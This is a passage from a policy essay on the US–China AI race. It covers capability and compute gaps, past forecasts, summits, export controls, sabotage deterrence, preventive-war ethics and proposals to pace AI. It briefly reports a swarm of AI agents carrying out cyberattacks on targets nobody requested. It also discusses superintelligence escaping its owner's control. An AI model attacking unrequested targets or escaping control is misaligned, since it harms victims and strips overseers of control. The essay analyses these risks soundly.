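One can doubt these claims and still accept that AI has advanced very fast. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the length of task that leading closed models (those that, unlike open-weight models, the public cannot download) can complete doubles every 5.5 months. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by the British and American government institutes that test AI, describes a simulated attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The two most reliable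 public models complete it in six or seven attempts out of ten.

### How close behind China is

Most estimates from the second half of 2026 put China three to eight months behind the United States. In October Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, told a Harvard audience that the American lead was about six months (The Harvard Crimson, *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development*, 2026). Ylli Bajraktari, who runs a think tank on technological competition, agreed that the United States was ahead but called the race increasingly "neck and neck". Chris McGuire, a former official, put the lead at six to eight months in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), published at the end of July. Chow had written nine days earlier, in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (2026),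 that the lead had seemingly shrunk to weeks.

Chow was writing just after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July. Moonshot said the model was comparable to the best American ones, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world. By mid-September it had dropped to ninth because American companies had released new models, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). The gap therefore looks smaller just after a Chinese launch than it does once American companies have released their next models.

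UK AISI and CAISI found a clear gap in hacking ability. In the 32-step simulated attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The institutes also gave the models 41 known flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser. The best American models exploited an average of 20 flaws to run arbitrary code, and Kimi K3 exploited none. McGuire read these results as a lag of about six months. However, the institutes called the results preliminary and based Kimi K3's overall cyber score on the 41 flaws alone.

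Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days an open-weight model took to match a closed model's earlier score. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's newer model, was 93 days behind. Mozilla gives a lag of about four months on one general index and 4.4 months on the length of tasks that models can handle. With that length doubling every 5.5 months, a 4.4-month lag means that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). These figures are only a rough guide to China's lag, because some open-weight models are American, including Amazon's Ergo, which was 177 days behind on Raschka's measure.

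The measured gap also depends on the choice of test. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against judging models from every period by one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark is a product of its time. On an old test, both countries' models may score near the maximum, which hides the gap. On a new test that is hard even for the best models, a slightly weaker model can score far lower. All these measures cover only models that companies have released.

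China is much further behind in computing power. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the computing power of one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye used satellite photographs of the cooling units to work out how much power the buildings could use, then estimated how many Huawei chips were running there. They put the site's computing power at about 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip used as a common unit, though the true figure could be from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much.

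Other estimates cover whole industries. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) compares the chips that the two companies produce, and *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) adds up the power capacity of data centres of all kinds.

| What is compared | China as a share of the American figure |
|---|---|
| Power capacity of all data centres (Everlyn and colleagues) | About 43 per cent |
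| Chips, including smuggled ones and ones rented abroad (Sullivan) | Near 40 per cent |
| Horinger and Colossus 2 (Cottier and Bye) | 7 per cent |
| Total computing power of the chips that Huawei and Nvidia produce (Somala and Bye) | About 4 per cent |

China has plenty of electricity and buildings but makes few advanced chips, so it looks stronger when measured in gigawatts than in chips. Sullivan's figure is the hardest to check because smuggling is not publicly recorded. Even the size of China's data centres is uncertain. Everlyn and colleagues found that published estimates differed by a factor of 15.

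Chinese models are closer to the frontier than Chinese chips are, partly because Chinese companies use American technology. According to McGuire, the White House said that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand and had used distillation, which means asking another company's model hundreds of thousands or millions of questions and training on the answers. Chow also credits Chinese improvements in algorithms. But to the extent that China depends on copying American models, it can keep within a few months of them but will find it hard to overtake them, because a company can distil a model only after someone else has built it.

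### Earlier forecasts of who would lead

People have been forecasting the outcome of this competition for about a decade, and some of their forecasts are now old enough to score.

| Date | Forecast or estimate | How it turned out |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | China's State Council: level with the world's best by 2020, leading in some areas by 2025, the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030 | Missed for language models in 2020; arguably met for open-weight models in 2025; 2030 still open |
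| November 2017 | Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company: China level by 2020, better by 2025, dominant by 2030 | Too favourable to China for 2020 and 2025 |
| October 2021 | Nicolas Chaillan, who had just resigned as the US Air Force's chief software officer: the contest with China is "already over" | Too favourable to China |
| Late 2022 | Some experts, according to Chow: the United States is three or more years ahead | Too favourable to the United States |
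| May 2024 | Schmidt: the United States is two or three years ahead | Too favourable to the United States |
| November 2025 | Jensen Huang, speaking as head of Nvidia: China "is going to win" | No date given; the United States still led a year later |

The two estimates of a lead of several years were proved wrong in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to one OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. Schmidt's forecast for 2025 was also wrong. In November 2025, the American institute CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking and found it the most capable Chinese model so far, but judged that it still lagged behind the leading American models.

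Six statements are a small sample, but Schmidt's were wrong in both directions. In 2017 people were extrapolating from China's rapid growth. By 2022 the United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China, and many assumed that this would hold China back for years, much as American analysts once assumed that a shortage of uranium was holding back the Soviet bomb. Some forecasters also had an interest in the answer. Huang wanted permission to sell chips to China, and Schmidt wanted the American government to do more about AI. Since early 2025, a simple prediction that China would stay some months behind would have been more accurate than any of their forecasts.

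### Whether China is trying to get there first

Rendall and colleagues think it far from clear that the two countries are racing. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and in their view China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, who concludes that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of these actors probably believe the story, but much of the lobbying comes from technology companies that would benefit.

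China's published plans mostly support this view. The 2017 plan aims for world leadership in AI but treats AI as an industry to build up. The State Council's "AI Plus" guidelines, issued in August 2025, mainly set targets for use, including take-up of AI agents and smart devices of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. A government that expected everything to depend on reaching superintelligence first would have little reason to focus its targets on use. But a government may leave some of its aims out of published plans, and the CIA misjudged Soviet cybernetics partly because it relied on publications.

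Others think China is racing. Jacob Helberg, a member of a congressional commission on China, said so in November 2024, when the commission recommended a large American AGI programme. The journalist Garrison Lovely replied that the commission's report offered hardly any evidence of this. The evidence about Chinese companies is better. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said his aim is AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described a path to superintelligence. Chinese leaders have also called for faster AI development, technological self-reliance and control of the risks.

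China's chip purchases suggest that its government is not rushing to build superintelligence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China had placed few orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip it could legally buy, because it was building up its own chip industry (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A government that expected superintelligence within two or three years, and thought it would be decisive, would surely buy every chip it could get. China seems to care more about not depending on the United States in ten years. However, Chinese companies may be getting better chips through smugglers and foreign data centres, which would make the low orders weaker evidence of the government's intentions.

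China could also be hiding a programme, and Debs and Monteiro's argument about secret arming applies here. A very large effort would need buildings and power supplies visible to satellites, but satellite images can't show what a data centre is computing. The most reasonable reading is that China wants to lead in AI and some of its companies are trying to build AGI, but there is little public evidence of a state-directed sprint. That could change, and Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that it already is.

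### The Trump–Xi summit of September 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI when Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. They agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold talks on AI in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), lists the same two results. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* that the two leaders made no formal AI agreement.

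The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Trump administration uses this term for AI in general, so the agreement does not mean that either government has committed to building superintelligence in the usual sense.

The November talks were to cover methods of testing AI and a direct line for warnings of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that the two countries' competition for AI supremacy would not affect this.

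None of this is strong evidence about whether China is racing. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and kept building missiles. Sullivan said in October that China was not yet ready for an agreement on slowing the most advanced AI. Each side also suspects that the other is worried about losing. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said before the summit that the United States wanted to talk because it feared China was gaining the advantage.

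### Whether coming first would be decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the basic argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). If AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days, the leading project would probably finish that change before any other had started it, and could then stop its rivals. If the change took decades, several projects would go through it at the same time. If it took months or years, either could happen.

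Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness* that the change would be fast because AI systems would take over AI research. He thought a lead of a year or two could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technology had been against Iraq in 1991. He also worried that superintelligence could neutralise a nuclear deterrent, for example by finding an enemy's missile submarines.

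People who agree that the United States is six months ahead can disagree about whether the lead matters, because that depends on how much progress happens in six months. Rendall and colleagues quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think that a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely unless countries agree to slow down. At that speed, ten times the usual, a six-month lead equals five years of ordinary progress. The United States had the atomic bomb four years before the Soviet Union did and could not dictate terms to it. At a hundred times the usual speed, a six-month lead would equal 50 years of ordinary progress, about the difference between the armies of 1895 and 1945.

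Fearon, who described the commitment problem, points out that a country also has to procure and produce the equipment its ideas require. It cannot track every enemy submarine until it has built the sensors, and building them could use up much of the lead. He also argues that nuclear-armed states could protect their deterrents with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome, and he asks how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a danger can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. That is a fair reply to anyone who dismisses the danger, but it gives no reason to think a decisive advantage is likely.

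Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, and Jim Mitre of the research institute RAND see several races instead of one. They think a country could build the best model and still lose ground to a rival that put AI to use faster. This fits China's emphasis on adoption and Bajraktari's complaint that China spreads cheap technology around the world, as it did with solar panels and drones. If Kahl and Mitre are right, the United States could lose influence even if China didn't reach superintelligence first, but the loss would be gradual and the United States could respond.

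A six-month lead in AI therefore might give a country a decisive advantage over a nuclear-armed rival, but this seems unlikely unless AI speeds up progress far more than tenfold. Nobody has enough evidence to justify a precise probability. Believing that a rival will gain such an advantage could do harm even if the belief is false, because a government that thinks it is about to lose its deterrent might be quicker to attack in a crisis.

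### Whether the advantage would last

Recent experience suggests leads in AI are short. DeepSeek took about four months to come close to OpenAI's new kind of model, and open-weight models still trail closed ones by roughly that long. Rendall and colleagues cite writers who expect espionage to make any advantage brief. They also think better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run.

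However, a future lead could last longer than today's. Distillation works only on models that outsiders can query. If a company kept its best model for its own research, competitors couldn't distill it, so the lag measured on released models may underestimate the company's lead. Chips are also harder to copy than software. Somala and Bye think Huawei is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030, and Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to stay far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028. If progress comes to depend mainly on how many AI researchers a country's chips can run, the American lead might grow.

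Even so, a lead of several years would become permanent only if the leader used it to stop others from catching up, perhaps by sabotaging their data centres or forcing them to accept inspections. Aschenbrenner hoped that Washington could negotiate from strength and then oversee an international safety regime. That hope depends on a forecast of what an American president would be willing to do to a nuclear-armed country. Truman and Eisenhower both had a large nuclear advantage over the Soviet Union, and neither used it to stop the Soviet programme.

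### Whether racing would secure it

There is some evidence that the United States can slow China down. Somala and Bye find that export controls limit Huawei's most important ways of increasing its computing power. But by Sullivan's figures, smuggling and remote access raise China's share of chips from 4 per cent to nearly 40 per cent. Chinese commentators also say that more controls would push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. They have an obvious reason to say so, but weak orders for the H200 suggest they may be right.

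Aschenbrenner's best argument for racing is that a country with a healthy lead can use some of that time to make its AI safe. But a six-month lead leaves little time for this. If the United States used four months on safety, it would have only two left. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro trails by only about three months, so a four-month delay would put the United States behind. Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner assumes China would not attack first, that Washington could intimidate or disarm it without unacceptable consequences, and that an American government would want to use its lead for safety. They also point out that an American monopoly could help a dictator at home.

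Their main objection is that neither country may be able to control a superintelligence. A race leaves less time to learn how and makes it harder for the two countries to work together on the problem. In the threshold formula, any extra risk of losing control is part of C, the cost of acting. The share of the danger that acting removes, e, would shrink and might turn negative if a declared American sprint led China to start its own. The case for racing therefore depends partly on how China would respond, and almost all the evidence about Chinese aims comes from a period when the US was still selling China chips.

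## Actions proposed or taken because of the AI race

The mildest response to the AI race has been to leave AI companies alone. Brian Babin, a Republican congressman from Texas, argues in *Trump sees the China threat* (2026) that the race depends on "smart policy, not government control". President Trump has signed an order to curtail state AI laws, according to Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0* (2026). In September 2026, the head of Anthropic, a leading American AI company, proposed a slowdown. Leavy's opinion piece *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026) raised the usual objection that slowing down would help China.

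This reasoning assumes that Chinese companies would overtake American ones that stopped to meet safety rules. But Chinese companies have had to put public chatbots through a government security review since August 2023, and they have still come within months of the best American models. The comparison is imperfect because the reviews are largely about political content. Light regulation in the United States would hardly alarm China, and Congress could reverse it. The harm from light regulation depends mostly on how dangerous the models become and whether they become dangerous before Congress acts.

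### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Katzke and Futerman, *The Manhattan Trap*, 2024). It wanted the government to sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give AI orders its highest priority rating, which obliges suppliers to fill them first.

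The original Manhattan Project took 0.4 per cent of American GDP in 1944, or about $120 billion a year in a $30 trillion economy. Technology companies already spend more than that on data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes several privately financed "AI Manhattan Projects" as already under way. A government programme would therefore change the secrecy and the declared aim of the work more than its funding. Secrecy kept most Los Alamos scientists from learning in 1944 that Germany had no bomb. A declared aim of reaching AGI first would give China its best reason yet to start its own programme, and the commission offered little evidence that China already had one.

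### Chip export controls

In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. A few weeks earlier, national security adviser Sullivan had said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible". Trump later loosened the rules enough for Nvidia to offer China its H200 chip.

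Anthropic has been among the strongest supporters of the controls. In December 2025 Tarun Chhabra, one of its executives, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most important factor within American control that could let China close the gap. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* (2026) credits the controls with part of the democracies' lead in computing power and says that the main task now is to avoid squandering that lead. Like Mulliner in 1909, the company has something to gain from the policy it supports, because it competes with Chinese models, as Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University has pointed out.

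By late 2026 the controls on chipmaking machines seemed to be working. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* reports a forecast that Huawei's computing power will fall from 4 per cent of Nvidia's to 2 per cent in 2027. The controls on finished chips have been much less effective. If Sullivan is even roughly right about how many chips Chinese companies smuggle in or rent abroad, enforcing the existing rules would reduce China's computing power far more than restricting Huawei further.

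Congress has begun to take up chip controls. Scissors and Wong (2026, *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*) say that the government cannot claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes for China. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills (Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). In July 2026 Anthropic also complained that Chinese rivals were catching up by distilling American models (Seth 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Pensalwar (2026, *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls*) urges Congress to go beyond chip controls.

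The main objection to chip export controls is that they push China towards self-sufficiency, as its weak orders for the H200 suggest. If China's chip industry needed nothing from abroad, the United States would have nothing to withhold. The controls therefore give up influence in the 2030s for a larger lead now, which makes sense only if the next few years matter most.

Anthropic thinks the window for acting is closing, and chose 2028 for its scenarios. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who writes the newsletter ChinAI, objects in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that he has heard since 2017 that AGI is two years away. He compares it to a basketball prospect who was "always two years away from being two years away". He also doubts that a country could turn a better model into military power almost at once. Ding is right that people keep announcing a closing window, and advocates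 of preventive action have done so since long before AI. But models have improved so much since 2017 that the early false alarms are weak evidence about the next two years. His second objection is stronger, because armies have been slow to absorb nearly every new technology.

China can retaliate against export controls. In December 2024, a day after the United States tightened its controls on chip exports, China banned exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in making chips, to the United States. An embargo can also give its target a reason to attack while it still has supplies. When the United States cut off Japan's oil in the summer of 1941, Japanese leaders knew roughly when their stocks would run out, and they attacked before then. Withholding chips is less dangerous, because armed forces can still operate ships and aircraft without new AI chips. But most of the world's best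 chips come from Taiwan, and China claims Taiwan, so the comparison with Japan is still relevant.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI. They think an attempt to monopolise superintelligence would invite a crippling response. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed. It is supposed to work like this:

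1. A state makes a bid for superintelligence. If it loses control of the system, every country is in danger. If it keeps control, its rivals are at its mercy.
2. The rivals lose either way, so they have good reason to sabotage the project. They might start by covertly spoiling a training run, then move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centres.
3. The first state can foresee this. It expects to lose its investment and perhaps start a war, so it does not make the bid.

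Hendrycks and colleagues say this already describes the position of the AI superpowers. To keep it stable, they recommend that states tell each other how they would respond to particular acts, let rivals see some of what happens in their data centres, and build those data centres far from cities.

Mutual assured AI malfunction differs from nuclear deterrence in an important way. A nuclear power retaliates after it sees that missiles have been launched, whereas under mutual assured AI malfunction a state would attack because it forecast that a rival's project would succeed. Such an attack would be preventive, and the decision to make it is subject to all the usual difficulties of forecasting.

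One difficulty is that nobody can say which training run amounts to a bid for dominance, because companies improve their models in many small steps and no single step seems worth a war. The same data centres also serve ordinary customers. Hendrycks and colleagues list defining escalation thresholds and watching rival projects among the "wicked" problems, which have no clear solution. A state could act very early and sabotage harmless work, or keep waiting for a clearer sign until it was too late.

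This is made worse by the difficulty of observing AI progress. Satellites cannot show what a data centre is computing, and a better algorithm might let a rival pull ahead without a new building. As in Debs and Monteiro's model of hidden arming, a state that cannot see what a rival is doing may strike one that has done nothing. Inspections would help, but they would also show inspectors what to sabotage. Iraq responded to the bombing of Osirak by hiding its nuclear work, and a government that expected sabotage would probably disperse and hide its chips too.

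One advantage of sabotage over bombing is that the attacker can deny it. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010 without starting a war. But Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium. An AI company saves copies of a model as it trains, so a spoiled training run might set it back only weeks. A saboteur would have to succeed repeatedly to remove much of the danger, and each success would make the victim more likely to identify the attacker and retaliate.

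### Military attack

Zachary Burdette and colleagues at RAND have studied when a government might use force to stop a rival's AGI. Their variables are close to those in the threshold formula. Leaders would consider how badly and for how long a rival's monopoly on AGI would hurt them, how far an attack would set the rival back, how likely the attack was to escalate, and whether less forceful measures would be enough. Burdette and colleagues conclude that leaders would be strongly tempted to attack only if they expected severe and lasting harm from waiting and believed that an attack would work, with consequences they could bear.

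An American government would find it hard to believe that it could stop China's AI development by force without serious retaliation. In 1963 Robert Johnson pointed out that the United States could strike China without being struck in return, and American officials still decided against attacking. China now has hundreds of nuclear warheads, many of which can reach American cities. Bombing a data centre would destroy chips and buildings, but copies of the models and the people who know how to build them would probably survive.

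The theory of preventive war also suggests that China is more likely to attack than the United States, because the state that expects to lose ground has the motive, and on current measures of AI that state is China. Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence could disable a nuclear deterrent, China and Russia would reasonably see an American project as a threat to their existence. They might then risk a limited attack on American data centres or chip factories with cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, hoping that the war would not escalate. Taiwan's chip factories are closer to China, and attacking them would be less likely to provoke a nuclear response than an attack on American soil.

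Schub thought that states of nearly equal power would fight only over a very large shift in power. A decisive advantage would be such a shift, so telling Americans that superintelligence will let them dictate terms to China also gives China a reason to think it might need to attack. China does not currently act as if it believes that superintelligence would give the United States this power.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also at RAND, propose preparing for a rival's AI advantage without trying to win the race. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* recommends making the American AI industry harder to disrupt and developing defences against whatever AI-enabled weapons a rival produces. The strategy is modelled on the Cold War, when both superpowers came to rely on forces that could survive a first strike. As with missile silos and submarines, many of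 the proposed measures would be worth having even if the forecast proved wrong, and they would give China less to fear than an American attempt to win the race. The strategy fails only if superintelligence proves so powerful that no country without it can withstand a rival that has it.

### Whether racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman accept the racers' main assumption, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and argue that this makes racing a mistake. Rivals would have reason to attack a project that could disarm them all. A system strong enough to defeat a superpower's army could also defeat its owner if it escaped control. The advantage would be decisive only if the system improved extremely fast, which would also make it hardest to control. If the owner did keep control, a few officials or executives would have power that no court or legislature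 could check.

Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who later wrote with Rendall about the risks of an AI race, reach a similar conclusion in *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), but they doubt the assumption that the winner could dominate everyone else. They also argue that a race would make nuclear war more likely and leave safety researchers too little time, while cooperation could deliver most of the benefits at much less risk.

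Together, the two papers leave little support for an all-out race. If coming first is decisive, racing is extremely dangerous, and if it is not, there is less reason to race. Their arguments are more compatible with moderate competition, because an advantage could be large enough to be worth having but too small to provoke an attack. In that case, faster adoption or chip controls might be sensible.

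Katzke and Futerman describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back than race if the other does too. The numbers below are invented ratings of how good each outcome is for the United States.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **The United States races** | 3 | 2 |

Suppose the outcome is worth 4 to the United States if both countries hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if only China races. If q is the probability that China holds back, holding back is worth 4q to the United States and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or q + 2. Holding back is therefore better when q is above two-thirds, and verification matters because it could raise q. But if racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, the United States would do better by racing whatever China did, which economists call a prisoner's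 dilemma. The disagreement over whether to race is therefore largely about whether winning alone would be better than nobody racing, which depends on how likely the winner is to lose control of the AI it has built.

The strongest reply to both papers concerns the zero in the table. If the United States held back and China did not, superintelligence would still arrive, perhaps a few months later, and a government that the United States cannot influence would decide how carefully to build it. Americans would have no frontier models on which to test safety methods, and they could no longer offer to hold back in exchange for China doing the same. Anthropic makes a version of this argument when it says that the countries leading in AI can shape the rules for it.

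The need to keep influence is a good argument against one country halting for long on its own. It is a weaker argument for racing to lead, because a country can keep its influence by staying near the front. Amodei admits that a company that is not in the lead can still move others towards better practices, though less strongly, and the same is probably true of countries.

Katzke and Futerman may be too hopeful about verification. They wrote in December 2024 that a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and would be separate from the rest of the economy, as nuclear weapons programmes usually were. By late 2026 the companies closest to superintelligence were selling their models to the public and using them to build the next ones, so inspectors would have to look inside ordinary businesses.

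### Proposals to pace AI

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that eventually had 1,386 signatures. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. They said nobody had slowed down already because each company and country was under intense pressure not to do so alone.

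Amodei followed in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that democratic governments and their companies agree on limits, and that democracies then try to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

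Amodei also wanted to keep powerful chips from China, and Chinese officials focused on that. The commerce ministry called his essay further proof that the United States was "pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei was trying to hold China back while admitting he would eventually need its cooperation. Tirpitz reacted similarly in 1912, when Churchill proposed a pause in shipbuilding while Britain was ahead. Offering to slow down can be consistent with restricting a rival's chips, since the rival can then bargain to have the controls lifted, but the leading country can hardly expect its rival to see it that way.

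On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a law for the most advanced AI. It would require companies to assess risks, submit to testing and admit evaluators. It would also let the government block models whose safeguards were inadequate for their abilities, and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one. He still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wants safety talks with China and opposes loosening export controls. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei answers worries about China by arguing that the United States has other ways to restrain it and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

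Anthropic took two steps on its own. It delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and as an experiment it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to research better ones. Comparing Anthropic with its American competitors, Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where they are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. OpenAI disclosed the same day that it had paused training of its most capable models in September, Parekh reports.

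The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated what these steps would achieve. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives its median results. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
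|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

The six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue in the meantime. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. A waiting period would have more effect because it would apply to one AI model after another. At first, though, each wait would delay progress by less than its full length, because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These estimates come from a single model of how AI progress speeds up, and Lifland describes the uncertainty as high.

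If the estimates are about right, Anthropic's own steps barely reduce the United States' lead over China and gain very little time. The 60-day wait would gain about four months, well short of the year or two that Amodei wanted, and could use up more than half of a six-month lead if China did not slow down. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, longer than any lead the United States could have. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing.

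An American slowdown might shrink the lead less than this comparison suggests. Chinese companies that train on the answers of American models would have to wait longer for better answers, so they would slow down somewhat too, though nobody has measured by how much.

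## How much evidence each kind of action should require

In *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War*, Dipert (2006) argues that the morality of striking first depends on how much evidence a state has and of what kind. Lawyers and philosophers have proposed several tests for that evidence, but the tests cover war and sabotage, not chip controls or cuts to safety research. Most AI policies therefore have to be judged by the action threshold instead.

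### Legal and moral tests for striking first

In 1837 British forces crossed the border near Niagara Falls and destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that had been supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, replied that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Deeks (2015), in *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, writes that many governments and scholars accept force against an attack that is about to happen, but few accept it against a threat whose time and place are unknown. The political scientist Michael Doyle, whom Deeks cites, points out that almost no use of force has met Webster's test. Green, in *Docking the Caroline*, notes that several scholars doubt the test's relevance to modern law.

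Thomas Oakley, a retired army lawyer, wants to keep the test but read it differently. In the Lieber Institute's *Through the Looking Glass, Again* (2026), he argues that the test requires necessity, and that an imminent attack is only one sign of necessity. On his reading, a state must face an armed attack or something equivalent, have no practicable alternative, and have "competent intelligence" that it needs to act now. A closing window for action can satisfy the last condition.

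In *Just and Unjust Wars*, the philosopher Michael Walzer rejects purely preventive war but would let a state strike before an attack is imminent when the enemy clearly intends harm, is actively preparing to do it, and will become much more dangerous if the state waits. He thinks Israel's strike on Egypt in June 1967 met this test, although Egypt probably did not plan to attack first. Egypt had massed troops on the border and closed a strait to Israeli ships, and its president had said that in a war he would aim to destroy Israel. Walzer does not count boasting as a threat, or the ordinary preparations of an arms race unless they break a limit that both sides have accepted. By this test, a Chinese training run would not justify an attack, however large it was. If the United States and China had agreed to limit training runs, a secret breach would be much better evidence of a threat.

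David Luban, another philosopher, argued in 2004 that wars would become too common if every state were permitted to wage preventive war, but he would allow a narrow exception for serious threats from rogue states. Luban (2016), a Russian translation of the central part of his article, excludes threats to a country's rising standard of living and dangers whose seriousness does not come from the target's deliberate acts. The first exclusion covers the fear that Chinese companies will win the AI market, and the second arguably covers the fear that one of them will accidentally lose control of its AI.

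In *Preemption, Prevention and Predation*, Shue (2005) argues that Luban underrates one danger of allowing preventive war. If neither of two rivals expects the other to strike first, each can wait, and its waiting makes the other safer. But if both accept preventive war, each has reason to fear a strike and therefore to strike first. Shue makes an exception for terrorists who would attack whatever anyone else did, because restraint cannot influence them. That exception does not fit China, which clearly responds to what the United States does. It banned gallium exports to the United States a day after new American chip controls.

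### Making people answer for their forecasts

*The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), by Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane, proposes a way to punish false claims. A state that wanted to attack would first present its evidence to the UN Security Council and agree to let an impartial body judge both the evidence and the attack afterwards. If that body found the claims false or the attack disproportionate, the attacker would face sanctions. If the attacker was right, the states that had opposed the attack could face sanctions instead. If the Council blocked the attack, the state could take its case to a coalition of democracies, under similar rules.

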